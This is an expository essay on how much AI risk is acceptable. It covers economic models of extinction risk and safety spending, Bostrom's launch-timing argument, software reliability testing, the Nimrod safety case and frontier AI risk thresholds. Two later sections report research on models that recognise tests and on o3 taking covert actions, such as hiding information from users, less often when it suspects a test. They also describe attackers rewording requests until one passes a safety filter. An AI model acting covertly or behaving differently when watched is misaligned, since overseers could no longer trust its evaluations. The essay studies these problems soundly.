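These results are for a yearly risk of 1%. At 2%, the right-hand side is 5, which is less than the present ratio of 6, so the best choice for the average American is not to use AI at all, whatever the curvature.

Poorer people should be more willing to take the risk. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption. They would accept the 2% yearly risk until their consumption reached 86% of the American average. So a person in a poor country may have good reason to want an AI system that most Americans would do better to refuse, although neither can accept the risk without exposing the other to it.

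### Longer lives

Jones's second model has a single decision. Launching AI carries a one-time extinction risk, and if people survive, growth rises from 2% a year to 10%, or consumption becomes infinite at once, an extreme version of what economists call a singularity. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest risk worth taking is

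1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI if people survive)

| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little at a γ of 2 because utility has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0, an average American's yearly utility is now 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If the alternative were staying at 6 forever, reaching 7 would justify a 1 in 7 risk of extinction. But ordinary growth would bring people closer to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk, to about 7%. With γ at 1 there is no ceiling, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that economists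 mostly use a γ above 1.

A lower death rate has a much larger effect because the ceiling doesn't limit it. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so both are measured in the same units. In the model, given the discount rate and the death rate, a future of constant quality is worth 50 years without AI and about 67 with it. That increase alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

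Jones also tries giving the future more weight, which can lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical benefit, the acceptable risk at a γ of 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because with so little discounting the longer-lived future is worth 2,000 years and the ordinary one about 180. Jones holds the birth rate constant here, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster, but he shows that the effect doesn't depend on this. If the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long, a planner who counts all life-years equally would accept a risk of up to 50%.

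A planner in these models regards a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and that treating extinction as worse would lower the acceptable risks. The models also leave out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024) extended the paper to include safety progress and growth from sources other than AI, and found that this growth weakens the case for taking large risks. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had hidden cases in which a pause was best.

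### How much to spend on safety

A second paper, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given. People divide their income between consumption, c, and safety, x, before a single extinction risk at the end of a period of T years. They maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where V is the utility of the rest of their lives and β discounts it. The risk falls as spending rises:

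δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year of GDP would remove a quarter of it. An American life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.

Jones's solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3% of GDP. If people also value one future generation as large as the present one, it is 29.5%. Across 10 million simulations with other values, and no weight on future generations, the average was 8.1%. About a third of the simulations gave zero spending, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans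 lost nearly 4% of GDP in responding to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

The 15.8% looks too high for the paper's own assumptions. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to an average American, whose share of the spending would be about $85,000. The model still produces a positive figure because it calculates the fall in risk from ten years of payments but includes only one year of lost consumption. When all ten years are included, the best spending in the baseline is zero.

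Safety research can still be worth funding after that correction. At an initial risk of 5%, the lower of two median estimates in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the corrected model gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. At the original 1% risk, valuing one future generation gives almost 3%. A cheap, effective safety measure would be worth its cost even at much lower risks.

Jones's simpler point also holds. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year of GDP per person. How much of that to spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, and there is hardly any evidence on that. Jones told Stanford's business school that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was (Gilson, 2026).

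Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, modelled scenarios in which AI takes over from humans, some of which end in extinction. They found that a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk across a wide range of parameters, and concluded that the world invests far too little in AI safety.

### Waiting to learn

In Jones's model, society already knows the risk when it decides how much AI to use. If the risk is unknown but becomes clearer with time, society has a reason to adopt AI slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

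In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, half the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is to use the technology first in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and add the others as that probability falls.

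If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption takes almost 60. A faster-growing technology should therefore spread more slowly, which is counterintuitive. One reason is that the damage from misuse grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that with fast growth, most of the benefits come far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of them.

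The result reverses if the damage in a sector is smaller than the new technology's output there. Faster growth then favours faster adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. A small chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is low.

Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the expected damage they ignore would correct this, but regulators would need a different rate for each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a simpler rule, which keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, can improve on having no regulation.

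The model measures harms such as disinformation, unemployment and cyberattacks as lost output, and it does not include the curved utility that drives Jones's results. It also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is plausible for dangers that researchers can find in a laboratory. Gans (2024) examines the same choice but focuses on how harms become known. If harms appear only in use, people learn little by waiting, and it may be better to use the technology early in a few places where it is easy to withdraw. Neither approach fits extinction well, because nobody could reverse it or learn from it afterwards.

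### Bostrom's case for launching

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, considers what people already alive could lose if it is delayed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

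He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for another 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to launch, doing so at once raises life expectancy as long as the probability x of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

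This claim is about life expectancy, and few people want to maximise that alone. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 people out of 100 would be an improvement if it let the other three live for 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models include discounting and a mild preference for security.

Discounting at 3% a year, with Bostrom's death rates, lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%, because centuries of extra life far in the future count for little. It also makes the acceptable risk differ widely between young and old. At that rate, someone with exactly 60 years left would accept a risk of about 15%, and someone with nine years left about 76%. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, and argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore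 favours launching sooner.

The choice may also be when to launch, rather than whether to. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level each year, then at a risk of 20%, another year's work reduces it to 18%. The chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 1 in 40. In Bostrom's model, 1 in 40 people die each year before the launch, so at that point the gain from waiting roughly equals the loss. A risk that starts at 50% would take about nine years to fall to 20%, so the best delay would be about nine years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually shorter than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

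A death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right life expectancy but overstates the early loss from waiting. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1 in 130 people die each year. With that rate, the gain from waiting would match the loss at a risk of about 7% instead of 20%, and the delay for a starting risk of 50% would be nearer 19 years. The true figures lie between those for the two rates, because death rates rise as the people now alive get older.

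Somebody who cares only about humanity's survival would wait even longer. They would ignore ordinary deaths and weigh the risk from AI only against the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept higher risks.

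Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. This advice depends on safety research speeding up as he assumes, and on developers being willing to stop when a launch would be most profitable. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers, or end with a sudden jump in AI abilities.

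In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote a technically correct calculation as though it supported acceleration in general. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a better view. He had planned a second analysis that included future generations but set it aside because of length. Without that analysis, the paper can't settle when to launch, even if all its numbers are right.

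### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The highest acceptable risk of extinction varies more with the assumptions than any other result. Jones's figures run from 0.9% (with a γ of 3, more weight on the future and no medical benefit) to any risk short of certain extinction (with a γ of 1 and infinite consumption). Bostrom's simplest case gives 97%. Most of the variation comes from whether AI lengthens life, how much a longer life is worth, and how sharply the value of extra consumption falls. Counting future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk.

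Other results are more robust. If γ is 2 or more, even infinite consumption would by itself justify only a small risk of extinction. Removing a 1% risk is worth a great deal even if only living people count, although how much to spend depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk. Firms that bear only part of the damage from a dangerous technology will adopt it too early at any growth rate, because others bear the rest.

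The case for accepting a large risk assumes that AI would bring medical progress that would not otherwise come. If medicine without AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 would be about 6%, instead of the 30% in Jones's table. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing, if it came before the launch of AI, could justify a much longer wait. The highest figures also come from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. If a safer launch were possible ten years later, launching now would mainly benefit people who would otherwise die in those ten years, but everyone alive would bear the extra risk.

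## When the probability of harm cannot be measured

Jones could assume extinction risks of 1% and 2% a year because he only wanted to see what would follow from them, but an operator who wants to refuse a safety measure has to defend the figures it uses. For example, the decision on the gas tank's second valve depends on the estimate that a large leak happens once every 500 years. If large leaks happened every 50 years, the valve would be worth its cost even without a disproportion factor. If they happened every 5,000 years, the owner could refuse it at a disproportion factor of 10.

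### Records, components and fault trees

The simplest way to estimate how often an accident happens is to count past accidents. Suppose 250 similar tanks have had ten large leaks in 20 years, or one leak per 500 tank-years. Even with a record this good, the usual 95% confidence interval spans almost a factor of four, from about one leak per 1,000 tank-years to one per 270.

When a whole system rarely fails, engineers use failure data for its parts, which are cheaper to test and may already have a failure record from earlier products. They combine these data in a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the accident and works back to its possible causes. They add the probabilities of faults that would each be enough to cause the accident, and multiply the probabilities of independent faults that would have to happen together.

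A valve on the tank might fail because its gas detector misses the leak (1 time in 200), because the signal to close doesn't arrive (1 in 200) or because the valve sticks (1 in 100). Together these give the tank's figure of 1 in 50. Two such valves would both fail 1 time in 2,500 if their faults were independent. In the example they both fail 1 time in 500, which is what the tree would give if a power cut disabled both of them about 1 time in 600. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and here it adds more to the chance of both valves failing than all the separate faults combined.

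Lee and colleagues point out that such methods suit systems whose parts engineers understand well and which always respond to the same input in the same way. The methods are harder to apply to software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that operators need a figure for software reliability to show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable. He found that they could obtain this figure in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Where operators can obtain it, those who only follow a software standard may miss worthwhile ways to reduce the risk.

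### How long a test would have to run

Software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start, and each one shows itself when a particular input arrives. But inputs arrive unpredictably, so analysts can still describe the failures by a rate, r, per hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a model in which the probability of running for t hours without a failure is

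e^(−rt)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs this probability to be no more than 0.05, which takes about 3/r hours without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Testing one copy | Testing 1,000 copies at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million per hour | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
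| 1 in 1 billion per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, made a related calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that testers of expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies.

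Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. A tester who starts out knowing nothing about a program, and sees it run for t hours without failing, can give it an even chance of running for another t hours. So to give it an even chance of running for a billion more hours, the tester needs a billion hours of testing without a failure. Less testing is enough only if the tester already had strong reasons to trust the program.

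Catastrophic failures in civil airliners were required to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour, a strict limit that Littlewood and Strigini thought reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use.

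A good development method is also weak evidence on its own. If a company's method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nobody knew beforehand how good the method was, the chance that the next product succeeds is 11 in 12, which is far too low for a reactor or an airliner.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), writing that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But the longer the test, the more the result depends on whether the simulator is right and whether the checking software can detect wrong answers. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone can show, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are easier to assess than an air traffic control network.

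Some engineers conclude that nobody should ask for probabilities of software failure, because the demand wastes money and encourages self-deception. They would rather improve the methods of checking software. Littlewood and Strigini reply that calling one method better than another means claiming that systems that pass it will have fewer accidents, which is a claim about probability. They are right, but their argument doesn't establish what the probability of failure is.

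### The chance that the argument is wrong

A longer test deals with bad luck in the sample. It doesn't deal with a mistake in the reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the probability only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe, the probability that people need is

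P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Further work on the original calculation that lowered its result from one in a billion to one in a trillion would make no noticeable difference to the total risk.

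A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists make mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

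The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the total risk depends on it. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be 1 in 10,000. If it were one in a million, the total would be only 2 in a billion. The lower figures may sometimes be right, because a machine can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed. This happened with a safety report for an American particle collider. Physicists had calculated a risk below 2 in a billion a year that the machine would create matter capable of destroying the Earth. They relied partly on the survival of planets and stars, but nobody could have made that argument if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this flaw. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion.

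Very small probability estimates should arouse suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva. No human argument is nearly that reliable. Three arguments by Mangano and Steven Giddings are better evidence that the collider is safe. First, black holes should evaporate. Second, if they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have revealed the danger. Third, if both of those arguments failed, the same process would have destroyed dense stars long ago. A mistake in one argument doesn't invalidate the others unless they share it.

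For ordinary hazards, the correction is small. The same two guesses would add 1 in a million to the gas tank's yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, an increase of about a fifth. But 1 in a million is ten times the illustrative AI limit from Buhl and colleagues. If a developer's argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the developer could meet that limit only if the chance of disaster given a flaw was below 1 in 10,000.

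### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression system. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had finished a safety case for it the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The safety case had taken almost four years and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* called it "riddled with errors", as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

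The reasoning went wrong before anyone assessed a hazard, because most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of successful flying. Even if the fleet had flown for 30 years without such a fire, the 3/r rule would exclude, with 95% confidence, only a rate above one fire every ten years across the fleet. The rule also requires conditions to stay the same, and these aircraft were getting older and flying more. According to Army Technology, the head of the project team told the inquest that an explosion in that compartment had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade, which it should have had, would have led to further action.

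Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, called such safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers set out to argue that an aircraft is safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing its safety case, and few knew it existed. He recommended the name "Risk Case" to remind writers that they are managing a risk, and wanted the armed forces to write the documents themselves.

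One disaster can't show how often safety cases are flawed, because investigators look hardest at the cases behind accidents. But Haddon-Cave pointed out that witnesses had made many of the same criticisms to Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly.

### Estimates for frontier AI

Frontier AI is harder to assess than an aircraft, partly because some of a model's abilities may be discovered only after release, as Lee and colleagues point out. Many tasks also have no agreed correct answer to score a model against, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may find that the supplier has changed it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that scientists lack a stable consensus on the risks because the technology changes so quickly.

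Researchers have nevertheless begun to build numerical risk models. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divided nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. They asked experts how an AI model with a given test score would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. The experts used the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their estimates. A computer simulation combined the answers.

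Such a model lets critics see which estimate they disagree with, but errors in the estimates multiply. If each of four factors could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 81 times too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that score only after 2030, but a model available in 2025 already had. Their poor forecast of a measurable ability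 is a reason for caution about their estimates of epidemic risk, which nobody can check so soon.

Forecasts differ more for extinction. In a tournament that the same institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, so using their average in a cost test would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

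### Confidence in an AI safety case

A developer may argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, rather than estimate the risk directly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify their confidence in one such argument, about cyberattacks. Their method required them to search for "defeaters", or reasons a step in the argument might fail. They found it hard to produce a credible number, but the attempt improved the safety case by exposing its weak points.

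The probability of harm is hard to estimate because doubts about each step of an argument accumulate. If a claim depends on ten independent steps and reviewers are 95% confident in each, they should be only about 60% confident in the whole claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues also had language models act as the expert panel so that other people could repeat the exercise. The resulting estimates are not necessarily accurate, since models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

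Confidence that a risk is low is also different from the risk itself. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its model poses a yearly risk below 1 in 10 million. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in the remaining 5% of cases, the overall yearly risk is about 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the claimed limit.

### Models that recognise a test

The 3/r rule assumes that the test is a fair sample of real use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. Running the same test for longer would never have exposed the problem.

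AI models can acquire a similar ability without anyone programming it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one test transcript and one real one, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. This result alone doesn't show that test scores are misleading, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use.

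Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made such reasoning more common, and more frequent when they suppressed it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, and we can't tell how much from the test results.

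### Attackers and identical copies

In the gas tank's fault tree, a leak doesn't make a spark more likely, but an attacker looks for the input that defeats a safeguard and can keep trying. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests. Someone who tries 1,000 different wordings, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Others can then copy the wording that worked, and for them the filter's failure rate is close to 100%.

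Attackers also respond to the defences, unlike mechanical faults. A second filter may lead an attacker to look for a wording that passes both, or to switch to another model. Analysts therefore can't simply multiply the two filters' probabilities of failure, and last year's number of attacks may be a poor guide to next year's. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

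Copies of a model create a different problem because they can all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 factories each use a control system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the systems are independent, about one fails each day. If they all run the same model and receive the same unusual input, there may be no failures for years and then 1,000 on one day. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but 1,000 on one day could overwhelm hospitals.

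Even programs written by separate teams fail together more often than they would by chance. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions shared far more failures than they would have if they had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every program, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Identical copies also share all their faults, so a developer who uses one copy of a model to check another can't treat the checker as an independent safeguard.

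Evidence does accumulate faster with many copies. A million copies would accumulate 3 billion hours of use in about four months. But this evidence arrives after people have been exposed to the risk, and the count starts again whenever the developer changes the model.

### Deciding without a reliable probability

Engineers have long dealt with uncertainty by adding a safety margin. If a cable will carry 10 tonnes, they may choose one that holds 50, so they don't need to know the exact chance of a 12-tonne load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this works only if failure becomes steadily more likely as some known stress increases. But software can handle a million difficult inputs and fail on an easy one. An AI developer can add a margin by assuming that users will get more out of a model than its testers did, but nobody knows how much more to assume.

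HSE expects operators to test their conclusions by varying the inputs. This sensitivity analysis can settle a question even when the probability is very uncertain. On the median answers in the epidemic survey, the safeguards would cut the yearly risk from 1.5% to 0.4%, preventing at least 1,100 expected deaths a year, worth about £2.5 billion at HSE's value of a prevented fatality. If the safeguards cost £100 million a year, they would be worthwhile even if the experts had overestimated the reduction 25-fold. But many decisions are less clear. When plausible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the analysis shows which input the decision depends on but not what its value is. It also varies only the inputs that somebody thought to include, so in the Nimrod safety case it would have varied the wrong ones.

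Under a precautionary rule, a regulator may act against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it is likely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a version in which the larger the possible disaster, the lower the probability needed to justify action. It compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The usual objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a large enough disaster. The dismal theorem's unlimited losses raise a similar problem. Ord and colleagues answer that some stories of disaster cancel out. For example, dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but not dropping it might too, and there is no reason to think either more likely.

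*Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the objection has little force for AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny. The tournament's 3% and 0.38% fit that description, but the doubts about those figures also apply to any rule that relies on them. Precaution also has to apply to precautionary measures, since a ban on AI can lead to deaths too.

Under a worst-case rule, the decision-maker ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This suits a choice between a possible catastrophe and a modest, certain loss. However, it treats a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe the same as a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance, even when people know which one they face. The rule also gives no answer when the options have equally bad worst outcomes. For example, if AI might cause a pandemic that kills everyone, but might also be the only means of stopping one that would happen without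 it, the worst outcome is the same whether or not people build it.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that when nobody can prove that a system meets a strict requirement, the authorities could openly set a looser one, at least for the system's first years of use. They regarded this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence supports. The approach works best when early failures are small enough to learn from. If the first failure could be catastrophic, the looser requirement exposes people to that risk from the first day of use.

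## How AI developers and regulators decide what risk is acceptable

For most AI systems, nobody knows how often the worst failures will happen. Driverless cars are easier to judge because governments already count road deaths. About 1,600 people die on Britain's roads each year, or roughly five for every billion miles driven. A regulator can therefore ask whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver.

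### The human driver as a benchmark

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers can authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so to an "acceptably safe" standard, a phrase also used in safety cases. The transport secretary writes the principles for judging this, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for roads to be safer overall.

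A careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark than an average one, since the average includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. If every car in Britain drove itself as safely as the average person drives, about 1,600 people would still die each year. But crash statistics cover all drivers, so officials have to estimate how much safer careful and competent drivers are.

The evidence so far is encouraging for less serious crashes, but there is little evidence about deaths. Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for the American robotaxi company Waymo, reported in 2025 on 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Americans have about 12 road deaths per billion miles, so at the national average we would expect only 0.7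 deaths over that distance. By the 3/r rule from software testing, a car would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below Britain's average. Waymo also chose which cities to drive in, so good results in Phoenix may not carry over to an icy road in Scotland.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to human performance as a benchmark because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. In San Francisco in 2023, for example, a driverless Cruise car hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. A human driver would probably have stopped and looked. Such incidents are a good reason to test for unusual failures, but a weaker reason to stop comparing AI with humans, because a car that kills fewer people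 than human drivers do is an improvement even if its crashes are stranger.

A comparison of total deaths can also hide a change in who dies. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 90 people in cars and 10 pedestrians a year, and driverless cars would kill 30 people in cars and 20 pedestrians. Total deaths would halve, but pedestrians, who don't get a ride in exchange for the risk, would be twice as likely to die.

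General-purpose AI has no human benchmark like the careful driver for self-driving cars. A model that writes software, advises patients and helps with laboratory work doesn't replace any one kind of worker, and the worst disasters people fear from it have never happened.

### Limits on risk and limits on ability

Developers can set a limit on a model's capabilities or on the harm it is expected to cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls these limits capability thresholds and risk thresholds. A capability threshold might be the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and reaching it would trigger extra safeguards. A risk threshold specifies a probability and a severity of harm, as the illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues does.

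An invented example shows how the two are connected. Suppose a developer will accept an added risk of 1 in 100,000 a year of a large biological attack. Each year ten people with some scientific training want to carry one out, the model would raise each one's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, and its safeguards stop 99% of them from getting help. The added risk is

10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

This is ten times the limit, so the developer needs safeguards that stop 99.9%. It could then require safeguards of that strength for any model with this ability, and its testers could apply the rule without estimating the risk each time. But if there were 100 would-be attackers instead of ten, the same rule would allow ten times the risk. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold takes into account how many people want to do harm and how well prepared everyone else is, but only if somebody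 can estimate these factors.

Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They found that companies mostly considered whether a model's abilities could lead to a disaster, and paid less attention to how likely this was. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues reported that capability thresholds were still standard practice, and that companies often left out the safety margins expected under European guidance. Some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others add safeguards, so outsiders have trouble comparing the thresholds.

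A cruder measure is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer. This number is easy to calculate, even before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer inspection.

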